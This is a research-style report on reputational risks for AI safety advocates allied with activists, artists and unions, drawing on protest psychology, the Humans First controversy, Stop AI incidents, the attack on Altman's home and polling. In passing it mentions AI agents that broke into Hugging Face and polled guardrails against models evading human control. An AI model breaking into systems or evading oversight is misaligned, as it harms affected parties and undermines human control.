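### Stereotypes of activists

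Nadia Bashir, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, and four colleagues found in 2013 that people may reject a message because of the kind of person who delivers it. *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* (Jarrett, 2014) describes the research, which comprised five studies and three pilots. In the pilots, Canadian students and Americans recruited online described feminists and environmentalists as militant, eccentric and unhygienic.

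In one of the main studies, some undergraduates read about a "typical" feminist, who took part in rallies, and others read about an unusual one, who raised money for feminist causes by holding social events. All of them then read the same article about the obstacles women face, supposedly written by the woman they had read about. Those who had read about the typical feminist saw her as more militant and eccentric, and they were less inclined to do anything for women's rights themselves. Bashir's team got much the same result from 140 Americans who read about an environmentalist. Part of the reason there seemed to be that people did not want to associate with him.

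Samples of this size can show that an effect exists, but they give only a rough estimate of how large it is. The study also measured stereotypes rather than varying them, so it is less certain that stereotypes explain the effect than that the effect exists. More importantly for alliances, participants judged an article by the image of its own author. The study didn't test whether they would trust a moderate policy analyst less after learning that the analyst had militant allies.

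### Extreme tactics

Protesters once blocked social psychologist Matthew Feinberg's way across the Berkeley campus. He agreed with their cause but struggled to sympathize with them, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. He and two colleagues later ran six experiments on how people react to extreme protest, which they defined as actions that seem harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports the results. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020).

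In six experiments, participants read about protests that were either moderate, such as a peaceful march, or extreme, such as blocking a highway. In all six, people gave less support to movements that used extreme tactics. In an experiment about animal rights, described in an early draft of the paper, average support was 3.07 for a group that marched peacefully and about 2.6 for groups that broke the law, for example by breaking into a laboratory. In five of the six experiments, those who reacted badly to the tactics also became less supportive of the cause itself. The researchers think that people judge extreme protest to be immoral, feel less for the protesters, and so identify with them less.

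Even sympathizers reacted this way. Conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who held up cars heading to a rally. Activists don't seem to expect this. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a pilot study of 121 activists, in which all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics. They generally thought such tactics would win people over.

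Later researchers agree that people dislike disruptive activists, but disagree about whether the cause suffers:

- *France.* *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 people, who read about a march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport, damage to infrastructure or no protest at all. The extreme actions reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies, and the worse the action, the bigger the drop.
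- *Australia and Britain.* Jarren Nylund and colleagues gave descriptions of climate protests to 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), disruption could turn people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action.
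- *Germany.* In a survey experiment that Joly helped to run, people disliked protests that obstructed them, but their support for the activists' goals did not change significantly.
- *Britain again.* Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, used 100 real news articles about disruptive protests. The preliminary results compare 2,573 people who each read one article with 649 who read none. Readers were 5% less likely to call themselves environmentalists (the baseline was 54%) but 3% more likely to support environmental policies (the baseline was 47%).

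The French experiment is the largest, but Vandeweerdt's is closest to how people normally hear about a protest. On balance, activists who use extreme tactics reliably damage their own image but only sometimes damage their cause. If AI protests work the same way, a disliked campaign might leave the public just as supportive of regulating AI but less willing to join anyone who calls for it. That would harm safety advocates who want to recruit members more than those who mainly want laws.

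### When radicals help moderates

Studies of extreme tactics mostly measure how the tactics affect the protesters and their cause. An AI safety organization that keeps to lobbying and research wants to know how they affect a more respectable group alongside the protesters. In 1984, the sociologist Herbert Haines named this the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates. He found that in the 1960s, white donors gave more to moderate Black organizations as more radical ones became prominent.

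Radicals may help moderates by making them look reasonable in comparison, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Or they may hurt moderates because people lump the two together and judge the moderates by the radicals' behavior. Psychologists call this assimilation or, more commonly, guilt by association.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested which is more common. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the experiments about extreme tactics. In the first of the new experiments, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group, then about a second group called People Against Cruelty to Animals. Every participant read the same description of the second group, which held peaceful demonstrations to raise awareness of how farms treat animals.

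The researchers varied the first group's agenda and tactics. Its agenda was either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals for food. Its tactics were either peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocking traffic and dousing streets and meat trucks with blood and entrails. Varying these separately matters because real radicals often have both extreme aims and extreme methods, which makes it hard to know which the public is reacting to. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, used the same design with two climate groups.

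The table gives average support for the moderate group in each case. The agenda figures are simple averages of the researchers' published means.

| The other group had | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics | 5.01 | 69.3 |
| Radical tactics | 5.25 | 73.2 |
| Moderate agenda | 5.11 | 71.0 |
| Radical agenda | 5.15 | 71.5 |

Radical tactics slightly increased support for the moderates in both experiments. The gain was about 0.14 standard deviations each time, so the two sets of participants gave almost completely overlapping answers. A radical agenda made no real difference to support for the moderates. Participants did care about the agenda itself, since in the animal rights experiment the group that wanted to end all use of animals scored only 2.53, against 4.46 for the group that wanted better farms. But they didn't hold the radical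 agenda against the moderates or give them credit for being milder.

*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) is a field study of support for a moderate group, Friends of the Earth, before and after a week of protests in Britain. From November 7 to 11, 2022, members of the climate group Just Stop Oil climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab, a research group that knew of the plan in advance, had the pollster YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of the same people just after. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

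For each extra point that people's awareness of Just Stop Oil rose, their support for Friends of the Earth rose by 0.09 points on average, and their identification with it by 0.14. But average awareness rose by only about 0.2 points, so this link accounts for roughly a third of an already small increase in support. The link may not be causal, because a United Nations climate conference was happening at the same time and people weren't randomly assigned to hear about the protests. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil also wasn't linked to more support for climate policies, and if anything the trend was slightly negative. The survey may have sharpened the contrast between the two groups by asking about them together.

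Other experiments have found the effect less consistently. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people read invented newspaper articles about protests that were peaceful, violent or a mixture. In the first, with 485 people and a campaign over university catering, the moderates benefited from having violent radicals alongside them. In the second, with 455 people and a campaign against fracking, the main result was that the radicals lost support. The French experiment, which had more participants than all the others here combined, found no benefit to a moderate group.

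According to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, Chamberlain and Madsen concluded in a 2025 review of research on flank effects that radicals usually either raise or lower support for moderates, that many studies find a gain, and that a loss is more likely when the radicals use violence. Moderates can benefit even if the public dislikes the radicals, but only if the public finds the radicals' concerns understandable and believes they haven't crossed a moral line.

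### Whether the public can tell allies apart

Radicals can make moderates look reasonable only if the public sees them as separate groups. Simpson and colleagues gave their groups different names and never suggested that they worked together. They warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents convinced the public, rightly or wrongly, that the groups were one. Their participants also read about one group straight after the other, which makes differences stand out. Someone who hears about a protest in March and a policy proposal in June may not remember that they came from different groups.

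When two organizations openly ally, they tell the public that they belong together, which their opponents would otherwise have to argue. Neither can then look moderate beside the other. Leicht sees this risk too. He accepts that radicals can help moderates when the two are clearly distinct, but doubts that safety groups with shared donors could look distinct enough.

In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderate group by 0.24. If the public treated the two as one group, the moderates might at worst lose the full 0.95 points, about four times what they would otherwise have gained. That is a rough upper limit on the harm from allying with a group that throws entrails at trucks. None of these experiments included a declared alliance, so nobody knows how much of the loss would pass to an ally.

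AI safety also lacks the climate movement's public recognition. Friends of the Earth has been a household name in Britain for decades, and after the M25 protests, 92% of people said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. But few people could name a moderate AI safety organization. Social Change Lab suggested that the benefit may be greatest in large movements, where the public can more easily tell the factions apart.

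Avoiding controversial allies doesn't always help either. Climate Matters also describes a study by Hendrik Meyer and colleagues that compared German news coverage of the Last Generation, known for blocking roads, with coverage of Fridays for Future, known for student marches. Quality newspapers discussed the marchers' aims, but right-wing populist outlets tended to portray both movements as criminal. An AI safety organization could expect similar treatment from its most determined critics even if it refused every alliance.

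Hostile coverage may do less harm than its targets fear. *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,907 people earned money from a task, read a news report about climate activists and then decided how much to give to a climate charity. Those who read a negative report gave slightly less than those who read a neutral one, but the difference might be due to chance.

Some safety advocates have already appeared in public with their allies. On February 28, 2026, PauseAI marched through London with the groups Pull the Plug and Mad Youth Organise. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) is an account by a creative worker who also took part as a media volunteer for Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for blocking roads. She wrote that the placards "weren't anti-technology" and that the marchers wanted a pause, but a hostile journalist would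 probably have noticed the Extinction Rebellion volunteer first. She counted thousands of marchers, whereas *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* puts attendance at PauseAI's London protest that month, presumably the same one, at around 300. If the lower figure is right, few Britons can have formed an opinion of AI safety from the march.

### Are artists and unions a radical flank?

Simpson and colleagues define a radical flank as a group within a larger movement whose agenda or tactics are noticeably more radical than those of the other groups. Artists and unions fit this definition poorly because they mostly want things that AI safety advocates are indifferent to, which places them at most in a neighboring movement. The researchers think flank effects might extend to neighboring movements, since most people have only a vague idea of the boundaries between movements, but they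 haven't tested this.

Artists and unions also mostly use ordinary tactics. Strikes, lawsuits and petitions are legal and familiar, and they rarely block traffic. Neo-Luddite rhetoric and calls to ban AI art may be extreme, but they concern aims rather than tactics, and in the experiments, one group's radical aims had almost no effect on support for another. Online harassment of people who post AI pictures, however, harms individuals, and an ally that encouraged it could become a liability.

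AI safety advocates can have more radical aims than their allies. PauseAI's demand for a halt, for example, goes further than most artists' demand for licenses. A cautious union official might also reasonably worry about being seen with people who predict the end of the world.

Stop AI is a more plausible radical flank for both groups. It opposes superintelligence, and UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares its approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both then condemned violence, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Attacks on AI executives would be an even clearer case of the violence that Chamberlain and Madsen associate with harm to moderates. But these risks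 come from people who share safety advocates' fear of superintelligence, so avoiding alliances with illustrators would not reduce them.

Many people also see artists and workers as ordinary and sympathetic. Gallup found that about two-thirds or more of Americans approved of labor unions in every year from 2021 to 2025. People may also judge activists differently when the activists are fighting for themselves. Burrows, Selvanathan and Lickel studied this in 2023, and according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, stereotypes of activists vary and some are positive. An illustrator who has lost commissions doesn't much resemble the militant, eccentric activist that Bashir's participants pictured.

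If people judge allies by each other, an open alliance with a well-liked group, such as nurses or screenwriters, should improve an advocate's image, just as one with vandals could harm it. Blurring the line between advocates and a well-liked ally would then help the advocates. The experiments on radical flanks can't confirm this, because the researchers chose allies that most people would dislike.

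No one appears to have published an experiment on AI protests or on an alliance between safety advocates and artists. The closest studies are about messaging. In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and said how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that human extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. The safety advocates' central message may therefore benefit more from an alliance than their allies' messages would.

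Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 where people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The message that worked with both conservatives and liberals began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved to the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, and ended with catastrophe. These listeners did not seem to mind hearing about lost jobs and disaster in the same message. But focus groups are small, and the participants judged a message, not the people who might deliver it.

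In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report a much larger experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They conclude that politicizing AI reduces the potential to mobilize people. Most American unions back Democrats, so a safety advocate who allied with them might lose some conservatives' support for that reason alone, even if those conservatives liked the screenwriters.

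## What damage has association done in practice?

No experiment has tested an alliance over AI, but critics had two opportunities in 2025 and 2026 to judge AI safety advocates by their associates. In the first case, a safety nonprofit created a populist campaign, which opponents called a fake. In the second, a few people who feared AI talked about violence, and prosecutors charged one of them with attempted murder. Artists and unions played little part in either case, so both are only a rough guide to how much an alliance with them might harm advocates' reputations.

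### Humans First

Joe Allen, a former concert rigger, spent five years warning the audience of Steve Bannon's *War Room* about AI. He doubted that AI would wipe out humanity, but he thought a social movement could draw on the warnings of people who believed it would. In 2025 he met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Their talks led to Humans First, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California in January 2026. The Center lent the group money, which the group would repay once donations came in.

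Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan movement with a left coalition led by Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, and a right coalition led by Amy Kremer. Kremer is a veteran of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009. She helped organize the Trump rally that preceded the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, but took no part in the riot.

The group held nine town halls in its first few weeks, according to Spitfire News, a newsletter whose writer attended one in a Manhattan church. More than fifty people came, most of them apparently liberal. An engineering student worried about entry-level jobs, and a therapist worried about patients who take their dilemmas to flattering chatbots. The writer liked the audience but distrusted the organizers' conservative partners, and asked who was paying. An organizer answered honestly that the Center for AI Safety had incubated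 the group, but this only reminded the writer of an older suspicion, which the Center disputes, that such nonprofits are a "smokescreen" for the biggest AI companies.

The bipartisan effort ended a month after that meeting. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that Humans First relaunched in April as an organization of "grassroots conservatives" who wanted an "America First AI policy", with Kremer as its chair.

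### The astroturf charge

Jordan Schachtel made the most detailed case against Humans First in *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in his newsletter, The Dossier. He complained that two employees of the Center for AI Safety had incorporated the group without publicizing that they worked there. He also said that the Center had received more than $12 million from Moskovitz's foundation, and that the group's Instagram account had shown hardly anyone except staff of organizations aligned with EA. He concluded that Humans First was a "censorship vehicle", built to win conservatives over to a left-wing plan for regulating AI.

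Schachtel was right about where the group came from. His accusation of censorship has much less support, since he quoted no proposal from Humans First to restrict what AI systems may say. Other critics were less careful. Sacks repeated the charge of a "censorship power play" on X, and Logan Dobson, of the consulting firm Targeted Victory, claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in the group's photographs were AI-generated.

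Kremer answered that she was "not for sale" and had not heard of effective altruism until a couple of months earlier. She told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had given the Center nothing for several years, and that Humans First had already separated from it when she joined. But the separation was incomplete. A fellow conservative recommended her for the job at the start of the year, around the time Zhang was incorporating the group, and in the summer she acknowledged that Humans First had still not repaid the Center's loan. She would not say how large the loan was.

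Jason Hausenloy, the Center's policy lead, had earlier said in a personal capacity that both organizations wanted ordinary Americans, not an elite, to make the decisions about AI. The Center itself did not respond to Transformer. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also supported the Center.

Kremer may believe everything she says about AI, and have decades of conservative campaigning behind her, but a sponsor with other aims could still be funding her work. Critics could keep asking about the sponsor for as long as the size of the loan stayed secret.

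### What Humans First lost

The clearest loss was the bipartisan structure, which had been the point of the project. Allen left because he did not want to choose a side. McCoy helped turn the left coalition into a separate organization and then left too. By August, neither organization had announced an executive director.

People who followed the split disagree about its cause. Kremer says that conservatives and progressives talk to their supporters differently, and that neither would trust a group tied to the other. She had wanted Trump to win in 2024, unlike her partners. Transformer accepts that this was a practical problem, but thinks the astroturf charge also played a significant part. Few people were making the charge, mostly on X and in private conversations in Washington, but they included Sacks and Andreessen, whom the president listens to. Only some of the attacks came early enough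 to have caused the split. Schachtel's essay in The Dossier did not, since it mentions the relaunch.

If the relaunch was meant to satisfy conservative critics, it failed. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, published in the conservative Daily Wire, cited the group's left-wing organizers and its use of Action Network, a platform for progressive campaigns, as signs that its conservatism was a pose. In July, Curtis (2026) made a similar accusation on Townhall in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*. By calling itself purely conservative, the group made its progressive organizers, whom a nonpartisan group could have acknowledged, look like something it was hiding.

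The conservatives whom Humans First wanted to recruit seem to have cared less. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on May 18 more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to have the most powerful AI models tested and approved before release. The group then planned a day of protest against data centers for July 18, with rallies in at least 13 places across five states, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). On July 22, Kremer was meeting lawmakers in Washington. In September, an anti-data-center bus tour was heading for key midterm states, and Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, expected it to create difficulties for Republican candidates in tight races. This doesn't show how many conservatives stayed away because of the charge, but the group could still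 find prominent conservative supporters.

More than 30 people protested against a data center in Kenilworth, New Jersey, alongside Humans First, but Transformer found that hardly anyone there knew much about the group except its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the protest, learned from a journalist that day that Kremer had been involved in January 6. She told reporters that she was there about the data center. A few progressives had written to her beforehand, worried that Humans First was aligned with white nationalism, immigration raids and attacks on women's rights, but they did not ask about effective altruism.

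Association therefore hurt Humans First in two ways. Well-connected conservatives distrusted it because of the Center and its donors, while some progressives distrusted it because of Kremer. The conservatives' distrust spread from safety advocates to their ally, whereas advocates usually fear the reverse. Kremer's reputation could in principle have hurt the Center too. Nathan Leamer, who helps to lead the advocacy arm of an industry-backed political committee, compared her to the officer who led the storming of the Bastille. But he was attacking Humans First, and the published criticism contains no example of anyone dismissing the Center's research because of her.

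Critics would probably have alleged hidden sponsors even if Humans First had never existed. The alliance gave them a better story, with a loan and a famous conservative in it, but Sacks had already described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025, months before the group was incorporated. In September 2026, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared the whole field to what it calls the censorship industry. One of its main targets was METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and has no popular following. That same week, Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, accused other organizations that warn about AI of having hidden backers.

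Humans First also partly confirms Leicht's prediction that a popular movement would drift toward causes that attract support more easily. It began with AI safety and within months was organizing rallies about data centers. It had not dropped AI safety, since the letter to Trump was about dangerous models, but the people in Kenilworth had come to stop a data center from being built.

### From populists to artists

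Unlike a union of actors or illustrators, Humans First, an alliance with populists, was created by the Center, which also recruited its leaders. SAG-AFTRA has its own members and was striking over AI before most safety advocates had thought of working with it, so it is hard to portray such a union as somebody else's invention.

Schachtel himself made a related concession. He attacked *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of shared principles that grew out of meetings organized with the Future of Life Institute, but he allowed that two of its conservative signers, Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, might be sincere, because they had doubted AI for years. The coalition's architects "didn't build these views", he wrote. "They harvested them." The same could be said of the actors, whose union, SAG-AFTRA, is listed as an endorser of the declaration. Other endorsers include PauseAI,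 ControlAI and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is part of the main American labor federation.

An artists' group that safety donors set up and funded would be as exposed as Humans First was, and so would an established union that took their money without telling its members. Partisan distrust would probably extend to unions too, because most of them back the Democratic Party, and Kremer could not keep her supporters in one organization with people who had voted for Kamala Harris.

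### Burning down the labs

Leicht also warned that a popular movement would attract people who say reckless things. The Center for AI Safety had this problem with John Sherman, a video producer who took up AI safety after reading a 2023 article by Yudkowsky. The Center hired him as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of a podcast in which he said that people should respond to the AI race by marching on the labs to "burn them down".

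Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives both sides' explanations. The Center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted his words and had meant that the public, once it understood the risk, would reasonably want to shut AI down. The Center lost someone it had hired to reach ordinary people. Acting so fast may have protected its standing with officials, but nobody has measured that. The case also did not involve an alliance, because Sherman was an employee and his main concern was human extinction.

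On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside because it had information that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, wanted to harm them. Callers told police that he had threatened to "murder people" at the company's offices. According to WIRED, OpenAI also told staff to take off their badges when they left the building and not to wear clothes with its logo.

Stop AI said that Kirchner had renounced nonviolence and, earlier that week, had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's funds. The group expelled him, told the police that it was worried about AI developers' safety, and warned the companies' security staff. It then found his home unlocked and empty. Nobody had found him by the following April.

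PauseAI US responded by explaining how little it had to do with Stop AI, though it acknowledged organizing one protest with Kirchner, in February 2024. Its director, Holly Elmore, had forced out Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter because they wanted to break the law in protests, and the two men later founded Stop AI. PauseAI US also makes volunteers sign a commitment to nonviolence and turns away signs that show blood. These precautions probably made its denials more believable, but reporters still wrote about both groups together after the next attack.

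### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair. Nobody was hurt. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that he was charged with attempted murder. At a July 8 hearing, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about Moreno-Gama's mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

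Two days after the fire, someone fired a gun near the house. Police arrested two other people, who reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, and it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

Moreno-Gama had been writing about existential risk from AI for some time. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* quotes him on "the end of human intellectual dominance" and "a race to the grave". According to KRDO, he also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with podcast hosts, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson. The published extracts do not mention stolen art or lost jobs.

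He had belonged to PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform, for about two years. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the violence and reported that he had posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had attended no events and held no position. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might want them.

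Critics seized on the deletion. Garry's List also complained that PauseAI had given him six "community roles". This may not contradict the group's denial, because a Discord role is a label on an account. Servers often use roles to show a member's interests or location, so someone can have six without doing anything for the organization. A more serious accusation was that moderators had once removed another member's complaint about violent talk instead of acting on it. PauseAI did not address this accusation in its statement.

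Stop AI had also encountered him when he joined its online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI wrote on X that he stopped posting after it answered with a firm yes, according to the Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026).

### Who took the blame

Within days, critics blamed the whole movement. Weiss-Blatt read Moreno-Gama's posts and described "a long radicalization process" shaped by talk of existential risk. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said doomers' ideas "do have consequences", as NonZero Newsletter reported. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, pointed to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and told doomers to look at what they had "helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Schachtel, who made the astroturf charge, wrote that the movement's followers were acting on a radical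 ideology. Three weeks later, RealClearMarkets' opinion piece *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) linked the attack to the November lockdown and advised activists to tone down "the doomer rhetoric".

These critics have some evidence. Moreno-Gama's writings repeat safety advocates' arguments, and someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may conclude that violence is justified. Weiss-Blatt claims only that apocalyptic warnings can push anxious young people toward violence, not that PauseAI called for it.

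But critics who blame warnings of extinction have to blame the industry too, because Altman himself signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Gizmodo recalled an even bleaker prediction he made in 2015. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment. PauseAI argues that frightened people are more dangerous when they have no peaceful group to join. Moreno-Gama's case can't settle this, because although he had access to two peaceful groups and is accused of attacking someone anyway, nobody knows how many other people such groups have kept from violence.

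Many people outside the field treated the attack as entertainment. One Reddit user admired anyone who could "pour a good cocktail in this weather". Instagram users, many apparently using their real names, asked where they could contribute to the suspect's bail. Transformer contrasts them with people in AI safety, who were quick to condemn the violence. Nobody counted the jokes, and people who post about a firebombing are not typical of the public. Still, the reaction complicates the idea that either safety advocates or their allies would be the respectable partner, harmed by association with a wilder one. The suspect had drawn on the advocates' arguments, but the people cheering him seem to have been mostly angry at billionaires.

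An artists' union considering a joint campaign with PauseAI might be asked about Moreno-Gama. The stigma could spread from safety advocates to their allies in this case, because the violence came out of fears of extinction. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an example from the other side of the backlash, shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman, where someone left a note reading "no data centers". If safety advocates had been campaigning with local opponents of data centers, they might have faced the questions instead.

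### Looking for measurable damage

Nobody appears to have measured how any of these events affected the reputation of AI safety advocates. The polls closest to the attack came before it. In an NBC News poll from March, 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) cites this poll as evidence that hostility to AI reaches far beyond doomers. A survey like the one YouGov ran around the motorway protests would have had to start before April 10, when pollsters could not have known that an attack was coming.

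The attack evidently did not make a pause unpopular, since almost half of Americans favored one in Politico's September poll. But the poll did not cover their views of the people who campaign for one.

There is no public record of a donor leaving, either. PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose president, Anthony Aguirre, condemned the violence on the day of the attack without criticizing PauseAI in the remarks OPB published. Humans First is harder to judge because it has not published how much it raised. It was trying to raise money while critics were calling it a front, so the charge may have cost it donations without anyone outside the group knowing.

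Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when somebody attacked Altman's house. When she landed, people began asking her about it, and she told Goldman that she was being "really smeared" with a connection to the attack. She lost time and attention that she badly wanted that week, but she did not report that anyone had canceled a meeting. Stop AI may have suffered more among its own members. Valerie Sizemore, one of its leaders, said some were anxious about being linked to the attack.

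Like Krishnan, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, criticized the movement's language, asking the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Neither is a legislator, and the press coverage quotes no member of Congress who refused to work with safety advocates because of the attack. Nine days after the attack, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that populist anger at AI companies had given those advocates a new opportunity. This coverage is only weak evidence that they lost nothing, since a congressional aide who stopped returning PauseAI's calls would be unlikely to tell a newspaper.

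## Does an anti-AI label hurt with the public?

Most Americans distrust AI, so a critic who calls safety advocates "anti-AI" may only be saying that they hold a popular opinion. But most Americans also want AI development to continue in some form, and they tend to choose safety rules over a ban when pollsters offer both. The label therefore probably does advocates little harm if the public takes it to mean "worried about AI", and more if the public takes it to mean "wants to stop AI". Polls are only indirect evidence, because pollsters ask about AI and policies, not about campaigners.

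### How Americans feel about AI

The AP-NORC Center, which polls for the Associated Press, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, just after the president and his allies had spent two weeks mocking fears of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Most Republicans (54%) and most Democrats (76%) chose "too quickly". Pew Research Center got nearly the same result in February, when 63% chose "too quickly", although Pew also let people answer "not sure" (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

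In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked about their day-to-day lives, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34% expected the opposite. Those figures had hardly changed since March, so the September attacks on AI safety don't seem to have made people like AI more, although alarming news in the same months could have canceled out an effect.

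Answers to questions like these depend on the wording, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, as 37% did in a Pew survey. In that survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The NBC News poll from March also found more negative views than positive ones.

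Many people who fear AI don't think about it much when they vote. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). People who pay so little attention to AI are unlikely to notice which groups have formed an alliance over it, or to think less of them for it. Voters may care more since the events of the summer, however.

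Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that more Americans were using AI even as their opinion of it got worse. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans are optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried that it will take jobs. A campaigner who seems to reject all AI would be asking many of these people to give up something they find useful.

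### Safety rules or a ban?

The most detailed evidence on bans comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. The institute is a think tank that favors regulating advanced AI, and it wrote the questions itself. It asked people to choose between pairs of policies drawn from three options:

- No regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal they do with AI.
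- Mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models, including guardrails to stop people using them to make bioweapons and to stop the models evading human control.
- A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

Voters preferred the standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred the ban to no regulation, by 63% to 17%, so support for the ban was about two-thirds lower when the alternative was the standards.

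The table compares these results with other questions about stopping AI.

| Proposal | Poll | Support | Opposition, or support for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban systems more powerful than today's until proven safe, rather than have no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% | 17% |
| The same ban, rather than mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% | 66% |
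| Build no AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% | 8% |
| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% | 47% preferred to slow down |

The third proposal is close to a ban, yet nearly four times as many people supported it as chose the ban over standards. One reason is that people could only agree or disagree with it, with no milder option to choose, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. The proposals also differ in substance, because someone could accept models a little more powerful than today's and still oppose building a machine smarter than humans.

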